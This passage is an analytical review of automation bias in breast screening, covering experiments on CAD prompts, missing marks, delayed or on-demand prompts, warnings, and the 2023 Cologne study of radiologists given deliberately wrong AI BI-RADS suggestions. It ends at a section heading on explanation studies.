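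However, neither study was well suited to finding such evidence, which would have required a record of where readers looked and for how long. Later researchers obtained this with eye tracking. The readers' notes might have helped, since someone who marks a cancer on the form but does not recall the woman has clearly seen it, but the 2004 paper analyses only the recall decisions.

Having readers record an opinion before they see the prompts might prevent errors in the search, but it would do less to prevent errors when a reader finds a doubtful feature and uses the software's output to decide about it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warn that the extra step could even make the search worse if it puts readers under more time pressure.

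### Why trusting an unmarked printout can make sense

The City group did not think that readers who were reassured by a missing prompt were necessarily careless. CAD marked so many healthy women's mammograms that a single prompt was weak evidence of cancer, but an unmarked printout was unusual and normally meant that there was no cancer.

Each trial set contained one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked healthy women, so roughly 15% of the unmarked cases were cancers, compared with 33% of all the trial's cases. A reader who saw no marks could therefore reasonably lower their estimate of the chance of cancer by about half.

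In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases (33%) were cancers, compared with 50% of all the cases. So an unmarked printout was still evidence against cancer, even in a set chosen for the software's failures. But readers who relied on their experience of the trial would have estimated an unmarked case's risk of cancer at about one in seven, when it was one in three.

In ordinary screening, the reassurance from an absence of marks would nearly always be justified. In the trial, CAD left four or five of the 60 cancers and 21 of the 120 healthy women unmarked. If it did the same among 1,000 women of whom nine had cancer, about 174 would have no marks. On average, fewer than one of those 174 would have cancer, a rate of about one in 250, compared with one in 110 among all the women. In a conference paper on the experiment, *Automation bias in medical decision making* (2005), Alberdi, Povyakalo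 and colleagues call reliance on missing prompts arguably rational for normal cases, but warn that it can harm decisions about hard-to-detect cancers.

That warning exposes a weakness in the argument, because the figure of one in 250 applies to a woman about whom nothing else is known. A reader who has already found a faint, doubtful feature needs to know how often CAD marks cancers of that kind. In the trial, CAD had missed most of the difficult cancers, so a missing mark on such a feature is weak evidence against cancer. These are also the features on which an uncertain reader is most likely to want help. A reader who gives every missing prompt the same weight will be right on average but will still make avoidable errors on the hardest cancers.

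The manufacturer's labelling was stricter, warning that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because the device had failed to mark it. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers could fully obey, since an expert may come to rely on the tool without realising it. They also argue that ignoring missing prompts would waste information. They suggest instead training readers in a rule of thumb that gives a missing prompt roughly the right weight, but they don't say what the rule should be. It would presumably have to differ between obvious and faint features, which would be hard to build into a rule of thumb.

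### How much of the gap came from the prompts?

Because the researchers designed the unaided study only after seeing the first results, they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but the mix of professions differed. Radiologists made up 60% of the readers with CAD and 32% of those without. The CAD group had one breast clinician and the unaided group had six.

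It is unclear which way this would bias the result. The difference may not matter much, because radiologists and radiographers had performed similarly in the trial. The City group could have checked, because it had unaided readings from the trial for all 20 readers in the first group and 11 of the 19 in the second. If the first group had already recalled fewer women in those readings, the comparison would need adjusting. The paper does not report such a check.

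Readers with CAD may have been less willing to recall women in general, which would fit several of the results. They recalled fewer women of every type, including those whose cancers CAD had correctly marked. A correct prompt should not make recall less likely, although the nine-percentage-point difference for those women was not significant. Average specificity was 90% with CAD and 86% without it, a difference that fell just short of significance (F = 3.91, when about 4.1 was needed).

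A rough calculation can separate this reluctance from any special effect of missing prompts. Suppose that each mammogram produces some level of suspicion in the reader, who recalls the woman if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that, for each type of case, these levels follow a bell curve. The percentages in the results table then show how much higher the threshold was in the group with CAD, measured in standard deviations:

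| Type of case | Difference in threshold |
|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 0.40 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 0.34 |
| Cancer, unmarked | 0.71 |
| Healthy, at least one mark | 0.28 |
| Healthy, unmarked | 0.38 |

Four of the five values are close together, as they would be if one group were more cautious about recalling anyone, and the exception is the value for unmarked cancers. If the readers with CAD had applied a threshold 0.35 higher throughout, they would have recalled about 33% of the unmarked cancers. They actually recalled 21%, compared with the unaided group's 46%. On this estimate, general caution could account for about half of the 25-point gap, and the other half may be an effect of seeing no marks. For cancers marked only in the wrong place, general caution could account for the whole gap.

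The reluctance might itself have been an effect of CAD. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who knows that prompts are coming may postpone judgement on a borderline case. The reader provisionally decides against recalling a woman whom, without CAD, they would have recalled to be safe, and waits to see whether the software marks anything. If it does not, the decision stands and she is not recalled. The reader has still followed the instructions, because the missing prompt did not change their mind.

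Gadala's doctoral thesis, supervised by two members of the City group, gives this idea some support. Gadala tested clinicians with a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of developing glaucoma within five years, and varied whether they knew in advance that they would receive its advice. Expecting the advice affected their decisions before they saw it, and Gadala also found evidence that users change their thresholds. This shows that such an effect is possible, although the task was quite different from reading mammograms.

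The British trial gives a reason to doubt that expecting prompts explains much of the readers' reluctance to recall in the later experiment. If expecting prompts generally had this effect, the same 50 people should have had lower sensitivity and higher specificity when they used CAD, but both averages barely changed. The reluctance therefore seems more likely to reflect differences between the two groups, unless something about the new set, such as its many unmarked cases, made readers more cautious about recalling.

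The trial also casts doubt on the size of the harm. If prompts had caused losses in the trial as large as those in the later experiment (even after excluding the six occult cancers), readers' error rate on the cancers that CAD missed would have risen by about 15 percentage points. It rose by only 2.3 points, and with more than 700 decisions in each condition, the trial would probably have detected a rise of 15.

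Part of the discrepancy may come from what readers expected. The 20 readers with CAD had learned to trust its sensitivity in the trial and then, without warning, were given a set in which it missed most of the cancers. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how readers treated the missed cancers, especially the difficult, unmarked ones. Informal conversations with readers suggested that they adjust to the number of cancers and software failures they expect in a set. An experiment that violates those expectations may produce a larger effect than ordinary use of a tool with stable performance.

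The researchers also accept that a set in which half the women have cancer cannot show how often these errors would occur in a clinic. They cite work by Rutter and Taplin, who found little correlation between readers' accuracy in a test and in practice. They argue, however, that the high proportion of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, because both read the same set. This is a fair answer to the claim that the high proportion alone produced the result, though the effect of missing prompts could still be larger or smaller where cancer is rare.

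The small number of mammograms is another limitation. The significance tests compared the readers' average scores, so they indicate whether similar readers would probably differ in the same way on these films, but they are much weaker evidence about other films. After the exclusions, the comparison for unmarked cancers included only five women, so one or two unusual cases could have changed the result considerably.

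## Search experiments that varied the accuracy and timing of prompts

The City group had to use the marks that the ImageChecker made, and the software tended to miss the cancers that readers also found hard. Other researchers controlled the prompts themselves, choosing how many abnormalities to leave unmarked, how many false marks to add and when people would see the prompts.

### Radiologists with good and bad prompts

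Zheng, Ganott and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh asked seven radiologists to read the same 120 cases five times, once unaided and four times with prompts of differing accuracy. Their paper appeared in *Radiology* in 2001, and Gur (2002) reprinted it in *Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas*. The cases contained 95 abnormalities, 66 of them cancers, and the researchers picked ones that were hard to see. Readers worked from a monitor, usually with one view of each breast and never with earlier mammograms.

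A computer program marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, choosing them at random so that the unmarked ones were not systematically the faintest. The false marks were real mistakes by the group's own CAD software, at a rate of about 0.5 or 2 per image. The marks were on the screen when the reader opened a case, but the reader could hide them.

With the most accurate prompts, which marked 90% of the abnormalities and made few false marks, the radiologists did significantly better than they had unaided. Their performance fell as the prompts became less accurate, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that radiologists could do worse with poor prompts than with none. The effect depended on the type of abnormality. The radiologists found about 60% of the clusters of calcium specks unaided and about 75% when the program marked 90% of them. For masses, the number of false marks mattered more.

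The average radiologist's results for the unmarked abnormalities were:

| Abnormalities marked | False marks per image | Number unmarked | Unmarked and missed | Of those, found in the unaided reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 47 | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 47 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

The researchers stress that misses rose when the program marked fewer abnormalities, but this is mostly because there were more unmarked abnormalities to miss. The share of unmarked abnormalities that were missed fell, from 57% when there were ten to between 31% and 38% when there were 47. The ten were probably harder than usual by chance, since the radiologists had missed nearly all of the same ones unaided.

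The last two rows make a fairer comparison because they differ only in the number of false marks. With four times as many false marks, all seven radiologists missed more of the unmarked abnormalities. The overall increase was not significant in the researchers' analysis (p = 0.16), but the increase was significant for abnormalities that the same reader had found unaided (p = 0.03). False marks therefore seem able to make readers miss abnormalities elsewhere in the image, in addition to causing any unnecessary recalls.

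The harm caused by the missing marks themselves is harder to estimate. In the same two conditions, the radiologists also missed 4.6 and 4.9 of the 48 correctly marked abnormalities after finding them unaided. A correct mark should not make an abnormality harder to find, so many of these losses probably reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings. The losses among the unmarked abnormalities, 3.0 and 5.7, were about the same size.

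Poller, a radiologist in the same department, tried a more extreme version with Zheng and other colleagues in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (2002). One reader ignored every marked region and searched only the rest of the image. This reader found 43% to 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, depending on the prompts, compared with 76% of abnormalities when there were no prompts. Again, the reader missed more abnormalities when there were more false marks. The result suggests that marks can interfere with a search even when the reader has decided not to use them. But it comes from one person, and part of the gap may reflect which abnormalities happened to be unmarked.

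### Lay participants and artificial targets

Experiments with radiologists are expensive, so psychologists have mostly tested other people. Diagnostic Imaging reported that Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eye movements of 47 observers, aged 24 on average, as they searched for a letter T among Ls. Ridley's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* reports that observers with CAD spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely. They found more of the marked targets but fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

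The British studies could not provide this kind of evidence for a shortened search. However, a T needs little interpretation once someone has seen it, so the task could show that prompts affect where people look but was poorly suited to showing whether a missing prompt leads someone to dismiss a doubtful feature.

In a 2017 experiment, Kunar and colleagues at the University of Warwick taught people with no medical training to look for cancers in mammograms. Correct prompts improved detection, but when the prompt was absent or in the wrong place, participants missed many more cancers than they did without CAD.

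Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, used a similar method to compare ways of showing the prompts. Each of two experiments had 20 participants, aged about 19 on average. The images were real mammograms of healthy breasts, and Kunar had pasted one of four cancers into some of them. In each condition, participants judged 1,000 images:

| Type of image | Correct mark | Mark in the wrong place | No mark |
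|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a cancer | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 900 without | – | 225 | 675 |

Although participants knew the prompts could be wrong, they missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers and 29% of cancers overall when the prompts appeared with the image in the second experiment. These figures imply they missed between 40% and 64% of the cancers with a missing or misplaced mark, depending on whether the 29% is a simple average of the three types or an average over all the cancers.

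As in the British trial, some reliance on missing marks was reasonable. Only 20 of the 695 unmarked images (3%) contained a cancer, compared with 10% of all the images. But Kunar had placed the cancers where anyone who looked straight at them could clearly distinguish them, so a participant who searched the whole image would have had little need for the prompts.

### Why rarity matters

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Kunar cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did.

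Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they end each search sooner and require more evidence before reporting one. Eye tracking supports the first reason, since people looking for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target. The effect also seems to occur in clinical practice. When Evans and colleagues added known cancers to clinical reading, trained readers missed 30% of them.

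Both habits could add to the harm from a missing mark. The missing mark alone may lead a reader to search for less time or doubt a faint feature. In a 2020 experiment using the letters T and L, Drew and colleagues found that wrong prompts did more harm when targets were rare.

Much of the evidence from trained readers comes from experiments in which abnormalities were far more common than in ordinary screening, so those experiments may have understated the effect of a wrong prompt there. Seventy-one per cent of the Pittsburgh cases contained an abnormality, and between a third and a half of the women in the British sets had cancer. Even Kunar's participants saw cancers about 11 times as often as English screening readers do.

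### Showing the prompts after a first search

One possible remedy is to have people search the image before they see the prompts, as the FDA required for CAD. Kunar's second experiment compared this with showing the prompts from the start. In the delayed condition, participants first answered without prompts, then saw the image again with any prompts it had and could change their answer.

Misses fell from 29% to 21% when the prompt was delayed, with no significant change in false alarms. Participants missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, but more when it was correct (11%, up from 6%). Kunar suggests that participants were more willing to dismiss a mark that contradicted them once they had committed to an answer. The delay made no significant difference when a cancer had no mark, so it did not solve the problem that had seemed most serious in the British experiments.

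The improvement for misplaced marks is also in some doubt. Participants reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so someone who overlooked the cancer but believed a false mark elsewhere would have counted as finding it. Kunar thinks such trust in the marks is the more likely explanation, because participants spent only about half a second on the second look, too little for a fresh search. However, if participants had simply trusted late marks more, those marks should have caused more false alarms on healthy images than early ones did, and they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore be real, with participants finding the cancer on the first look, before a false mark could distract them.

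The benefit of delaying prompts also depends on the accuracy of the software, which correctly marked only 60% of the cancers here. The delay helped when the software was wrong but did harm when it was right, so the benefit would shrink as the software improved. If the effects stayed the same size, a rough calculation suggests that delayed prompts would lead to more misses than immediate ones once the software correctly marked somewhere between 74% and 85% of cancers.

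Expecting prompts may also make the first search less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2019), in which people covered less of an image before the prompts appeared than they did when no prompts were coming. Kunar argues that her own results suggest otherwise, but her participants had CAD in both conditions, so the comparison cannot show whether expecting it made their first search worse.

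### Prompts on request

In Kunar's first experiment, participants could ask to see the prompts after giving an answer, and they did so on only 34% of trials. They were not significantly more likely to ask when a cancer was present. Compared with prompts that always appeared, optional prompts led to more misses (32% against 26%) but far fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Many participants were evidently rushing, since Kunar discarded about 14% of the responses, nearly all because they came within a fifth of a second.

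Hupse and colleagues in the Netherlands tested a system that hid its marks until the reader queried a location, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* described. If the software had marked that spot, it showed the mark and a score for how suspicious the area was. According to Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, the researchers found this more effective for masses than ordinary prompts and thought it could lead to earlier detection without more false-positive recalls.

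Kunar's participants could ask whether they had overlooked anything, while Hupse's readers asked about something they had already noticed. Asking about a noticed finding may help the reader interpret it and avoids most of the false marks, but it cannot draw attention to a cancer the reader has not seen. Hupse's test set also contained a high proportion of cancers, and its readers, like Kunar's participants, made limited use of the option.

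### Warnings that the software can be wrong

The Warwick researchers later tried warnings instead of changing the display. In each of three experiments, 20 people read a message about the benefits of CAD and another 20 read one about its drawbacks.

The first warning, a mild one that the prompts were likely to cause missed cancers if used incorrectly, made no difference to misses or false alarms. In the second experiment, half the images contained a cancer. The researchers told one group to ignore the prompts because they were often wrong, and told the other group to use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms over marks on healthy images. They did not miss significantly more of the correctly marked cancers, so they had evidently not managed to ignore the prompts altogether.

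In the third experiment, only 10% of the images contained a cancer. The strong warning again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. None of the warnings significantly reduced misses of unmarked cancers, perhaps because they told people to distrust the marks but did not mention what a missing mark might mean.

The evidence that strong warnings work is also limited. The reduction in misses in the second experiment was only just significant (p = 0.04). There was no group without a message, so praise for the software could have caused part of the difference by making the other group rely on it more. A screening service that uses CAD could hardly tell its readers to ignore it, so it would need a milder warning, and the only mild one tested had no effect.

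### From lay participants to trained readers

Researchers who use lay participants argue that experts and novices search with the same basic visual system. This is a reasonable basis for studying how a bright box attracts attention or how the rarity of targets affects the decision to stop looking. Using lay participants also allows experiments with thousands of images, which few radiologists would have time for.

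But the participants had learned to recognise only four cancers, and in Kunar's second experiment they gave their first answer after an average of 1.25 seconds. They had no experience of what healthy breasts look like and did not know which cancers CAD tends to miss. They also did not have to decide whether a faint irregularity justified a recall.

Some studies of trained readers had similar results. Taplin and colleagues tested radiologists on 341 mammograms. According to Patient Care Online, the radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible lesion when CAD had left it unmarked than when they read without CAD. In a more recent study, reported in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists' visual search changed when an AI system's suggestions were false but not when they were true.

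Students and radiologists seem to differ most in how they respond to correct prompts. Kunar's student participants missed 6% of correctly marked cancers when the marks appeared from the start. Radiologists in a University of Chicago study dismissed 70% of correct marks, often because they believed the findings were benign, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but radiologists who have dismissed hundreds of false marks have a reason for scepticism that a student in a two-hour session lacks. The Warwick experiments may therefore overestimate how readily a trained reader would follow a mark, whether right or wrong.

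## The 2023 Cologne experiment with deliberately wrong BI-RADS suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when software suggests a wrong BI-RADS category, whereas the earlier experiments had used marks. The study, led from University Hospital Cologne, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers collected no unaided ratings, so these figures do not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone.

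### A simulated AI system

The radiologists believed they were using a newly developed AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026). The system was actually a simulation, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong.

The researchers used 50 mammograms taken between January 2017 and December 2019. A reader loaded a mammogram, ran the supposed evaluation and saw the result with a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that the system had supposedly found relevant. The reader could also turn the heatmap off, according to the figure captions in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The heatmap could therefore appear to support the suggested category, and the main results do not separate the influence of the category from that of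 the heatmap.

The first ten mammograms were officially a training set, and every suggestion was correct. In the 40 mammograms that followed, 12 suggestions (30%) were wrong. A tool with that error rate would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so readers who recognised the first ten suggestions as correct had good reason to think the tool was more accurate than it was.

As in the City group's second study, the tool became worse without warning. Readers who had seen a few errors early on might have been more careful.

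### How inexperienced were the readers?

Published accounts of the experiment seem to differ on how experienced its readers were. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a news report on AuntMinnie.com, gives average experience of 2.8 years for the inexperienced group, 5.4 for the moderately experienced and 15.2 for the very experienced. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives averages of five months, 13 months and 129.6 months (nearly 11 years).

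The two sets of figures most likely differ because the first covers all work in radiology and the second covers only mammography. A doctor may spend two years on chest X-rays and CT scans before reading their first mammogram.

A third account, *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), from Breastcancer.org, says that the inexperienced readers had between zero and two months of mammography experience. If that were the full range, the average could not be five months. Perhaps most of the group had two months or less, and one or two people with much more raised the average.

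The labels overstate the readers' experience. The "moderately experienced" readers had spent about a year on mammography, so 22 of the 27 participants were near the start of their training in it. The other five averaged more than a decade, so the experiment provides little evidence about readers in between. By contrast, all 50 readers in the British trial were experienced in screening.

### Right and wrong suggestions

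The average results were:

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Correct category when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct category when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

All three differences between right and wrong suggestions were statistically significant. When the suggestion was right, the groups did not differ significantly.

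The percentages for wrong suggestions do not correspond to whole numbers of ratings if each reader's score covered 12 mammograms. They fit exactly if it covered 11, as 24 of 121, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55, so the analysis may have left out one mammogram, which would hardly change the result. On the same assumption, the average and standard deviation for the five very experienced readers imply individual scores of 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 out of 11. Their low average therefore reflects poor scores from all five, rather than a mix of four who followed the system and one who ignored it.

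The scores in the row for right suggestions are nearly identical across experience levels, which may be the clearest sign that the radiologists used the system. Readers with a few months of mammography experience would not normally match colleagues with a decade of it. Unless the mammograms with right suggestions were all easy, the suggestions must have raised the inexperienced readers' scores close to those of the experts.

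But none of the groups simply copied the AI's suggestions. Readers who did so every time would have scored 100% when the suggestions were right and 0% when they were wrong, and even the inexperienced readers rejected about one right suggestion in five. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers' concern that radiologists who come to trust an AI system may "stop critically engaging" with it.

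Inexperienced readers would have done better by copying the suggestions. Accepting every suggestion in the second set would have given the correct rating for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Based on the percentages in the table, the average inexperienced reader got about 25 right. That reader departed from about six correct suggestions and correctly rated only two or three of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The average very experienced reader departed from five correct suggestions but correctly rated five or six of the mammograms with wrong ones, for a total roughly equal to the system's. Inexperienced readers were evidently willing to disagree with the suggestions but could not tell which ones were wrong.

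### The degree of bias

A wrong answer after a wrong suggestion does not prove that the reader followed it. If a mammogram belongs in category 2 and the system suggests 4, the suggestion may or may not have influenced a reader who chooses 3. Dratsch and colleagues therefore also calculated a "degree of bias", meant to measure how far readers' ratings followed the incorrect suggestions.

For suggestions that were too high, the average degree of bias was 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced readers and 1.2 among very experienced readers. The abstract gives no unit, but the score is probably each reader's total over all the mammograms with suggestions that were too high, because an average shift of four per mammogram would mean that every inexperienced reader had moved from category 1 to category 5 each time. If so, the inexperienced readers accumulated more than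 three times as much bias as the very experienced ones. That difference was fairly clear (p = 0.009), while the difference between the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups only just reached significance (p = 0.044).

The abstract reports these differences between the groups only for suggestions that were too high. A reader who accepts such a suggestion makes an error of commission and may send a healthy woman for an unnecessary biopsy. Accepting a suggestion that is too low can lead to a missed cancer, but the figures of 4.0, 2.4 and 1.2 are not evidence that inexperienced readers were more susceptible to that error.

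### Confidence and reading times

Diagnostic Imaging reported that, on a ten-point scale, the inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 and their own skill at assigning BI-RADS categories a median of 2. The system was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%. The rating of 9 suggests that many of these readers had not noticed how often the system was wrong, although it is not necessarily an estimate of 90%.

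The inexperienced readers were less confident in their ratings than the other two groups, and Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this may have made them more vulnerable to bad advice. Their low confidence was reasonable. Someone who has read mammograms for a few months should usually defer to a system that seems to be right nine times in ten, but this system was less accurate than it seemed.

Both inexperienced and experienced radiologists got faster as they went along, according to RSNA's caption, which reports the average time per mammogram over successive batches of ten. They might have been checking the suggestions less carefully, but people also speed up as they get used to unfamiliar software. Without a group that read the same mammograms unaided, we cannot tell from the times which explanation is right.

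### What a lower error rate would do

Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The effect of a different rate is easy to estimate if readers respond to each right or wrong suggestion as they did in the experiment. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with right suggestions + *e* × accuracy with wrong suggestions

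For the inexperienced readers at the experiment's own rate, this is 0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8 = 61.7%. The results for each group at 30% and at 5% are:

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| 5% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

If 5% of the suggestions were wrong, the gap in overall accuracy between the least and most experienced readers would shrink from nearly ten percentage points to less than four. The least experienced readers would still misread four out of five of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, but a service that looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that they were doing almost as well as the most experienced.

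The calculation probably makes the more accurate system look better than it is. Readers who rarely catch a tool making a mistake have more reason to trust it, so they might correct a smaller share of its errors than the Cologne readers did. The experiment used only one error rate, so it cannot show how large that change would be.

### No unaided reading

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared reading with the system to reading without it. Without that comparison, the difference in readers' accuracy between right and wrong suggestions cannot be separated into benefit and harm. A right suggestion can help a reader who would otherwise have chosen the wrong category, and a wrong one can mislead a reader who would otherwise have been correct.

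Let *u* be the unaided accuracy of the inexperienced readers, and suppose that the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally difficult. Then

79.7 − 19.8 = (79.7 − *u*) + (*u* − 19.8)

where the first bracket is the benefit of right suggestions and the second is the harm from wrong ones. The two always add up to 59.9 points, whatever *u* is. If these readers would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions gained them about 20 points and wrong ones cost them about 40. If they would have scored 30%, the gain was about 50 points and the loss only 10.

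A figure as low as 30% is conceivable for people with so little practice. Someone who picked at random from categories 1 to 5 would be right 20% of the time, about as often as the inexperienced readers were when the suggestions were wrong. Without suggestions, they would presumably do better than chance, since even a novice can recognise an obvious tumour. Still, if their unaided accuracy was below about 62%, they did better overall with this system than without it, even though it was wrong in 30% of the cases.

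The very experienced readers beat the inexperienced ones by 26 points on the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Part of that lead would have existed without any suggestions, because experts are better at assigning BI-RADS categories. The 26 points therefore overstate how much better the experts resisted the wrong suggestions, unless the two groups would have scored the same unaided.

A study of brain scans shows what unaided reading adds. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. In the cases where the AI system had falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), each group made 30 ratings in each condition. The number of ratings of "unremarkable" was:

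| | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the three groups performed almost the same, so ordinary skill can hardly explain the differences in the right-hand column. Like the Cologne result, these differences suggest that false alarms influence novices most. But the very experienced readers did not change on this measure, while the very experienced radiologists in Cologne seemed to lose 37 points. The different organ, different task and small number of readers could explain this discrepancy, or something other than the suggestions may have caused some of the apparent loss among the Cologne experts.

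### Were the mammograms the same?

The choice of images could have produced this result. A fair test would give half the readers a right suggestion for a particular mammogram and the other half a wrong one, then swap the roles for the next mammogram, so that each image served as its own control. If every reader instead received wrong suggestions for the same 12 mammograms, those 12 might have been harder to read than the rest.

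The abstract of Dratsch and colleagues' paper describes 12 mammograms with an incorrect BI-RADS category but does not mention showing the same images to other readers with the correct one. A later review, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), says that accuracy collapsed "despite the underlying images being identical", which would be true only if each image had carried correct suggestions for some readers and incorrect ones for others.

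Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because it compares each reader's ratings under right and wrong suggestions. This praise seems too generous. The comparison rules out differences between readers as the cause of the drop in accuracy, but differences between mammograms could still explain it unless the right and wrong suggestions were swapped for some readers.

According to Health Imaging, readers were more likely to choose a particular wrong category when the system had suggested it. This is some evidence that the suggestions contributed to the errors, because difficult images alone should produce more scattered errors.

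Even this evidence is less decisive than it looks, because BI-RADS is a bounded scale. A suggested category can be too high only if the correct one is fairly low, and most of the possible wrong categories are then also too high. A struggling reader who had seen no suggestion would probably tend to err in the same direction.

The drop was at least 37 points in every group, and it would still take a large imbalance in difficulty to produce all of it. Novices also scored at expert level when the suggestions were right, so the system very likely influenced the readers' ratings. The experiment is much weaker evidence for the size of that influence. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, cites it to show that even the most experienced readers were subject to automation bias. The experiment probably supports that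 claim, but it doesn't establish that bad advice lowered those readers' scores by 37 points.

### A wrong category is not a missed cancer

The Cologne experiment measured whether readers chose the correct BI-RADS category, while the British experiments measured whether they recalled the woman, which is closer to what matters for her health. The two measures can give different results because some category errors have no practical consequences and others are dangerous.

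Scoring each BI-RADS category as correct or incorrect counts all errors equally, although their consequences for the woman differ. If a reader rates a category 2 mammogram as 1, she returns to routine screening either way. Rating an obvious cancer 4 instead of 5 also matters little, because both ratings lead to a biopsy. But a wrong suggestion that moves a harmless finding from 2 to 3 leads to an extra examination in six months, and one that moves a cancer from 4 to 2 means that the woman doesn't get a biopsy and the cancer keeps growing.

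The drop from 80% to 20% therefore cannot be converted into a number of missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies. That would require knowing how many of the wrong suggestions implied a different course of action from the correct category, and how often the readers' ratings did too.

The categories treated as correct are also open to some doubt. The very experienced readers disagreed with the correct category about 18% of the time even when the system had suggested it. They may have been careless in a test that did not affect patient care, or some of the mammograms may have fallen in the middle categories, where good readers often differ.

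Sánchez notes that the readings in this experiment had no clinical consequences. A radiologist who will have to explain a missed cancer to a patient has more reason to check a suggestion. However, Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias could be a concern in screening because the work is repetitive and standardised, and a session of 50 mammograms does little to reproduce that monotony.

### Proposed safeguards

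Dratsch described three possible safeguards in the press release. An AI system could display the probability of each of its outputs, so that users know which ones are uncertain. Users could also learn how the system reaches its outputs, and be made to feel accountable for their own decisions.

The experiment tested none of these. Displaying a probability would help only if the system's confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong, and a high number beside a wrong suggestion might make it even more persuasive. Teaching users about the system's reasoning may also do little. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), which reports a companion experiment by some of the same researchers, found that explanations had little effect on whether radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

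Pascal Baltzer, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, wrote an accompanying editorial, "Automation Bias in Breast AI". He recommended continuous training in the tools' strengths and limits, and accountability through performance benchmarks and regular feedback. He also wanted developers to make their algorithms transparent and validate them properly. Breastcancer.org's article says that such strategies "can eliminate" automation bias, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence allows.

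Feedback addresses the Cologne readers' clearest weakness, their inability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but it is hard to provide in ordinary screening. A reader who wrongly accepts a benign category may not find out until the woman returns with an interval cancer, perhaps two years later, and may never connect the cancer with the suggestion. Test sets with known diagnoses could give quicker feedback, provided they include cases that the service's own software gets wrong.

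Baltzer's remaining proposal was to run AI in the background as a triage system that sorts cases and shows the reader a result only when it is likely to help. Readers cannot be misled by a suggestion they do not see. But if the system scored a case too low, only one reader might examine the woman's mammogram instead of two. A reader who knew how the sorting worked might also treat the absence of a result as reassurance, much as the British readers had treated an unmarked printout.

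## Whether explanations stop readers following wrong advice

Dratsch suggested that radiologists might resist wrong suggestions better if they understood how an AI system reached them. Two mammography experiments tested versions of this idea. In the companion to the Cologne study, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists different amounts of explanation and found no significant effect. But in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) found that heatmaps roughly halved how often six radiologists followed wrong advice. That benefit may depend on how the researchers created the errors and on the heatmaps coming last.

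### Ninety-two radiologists and 15 mammograms

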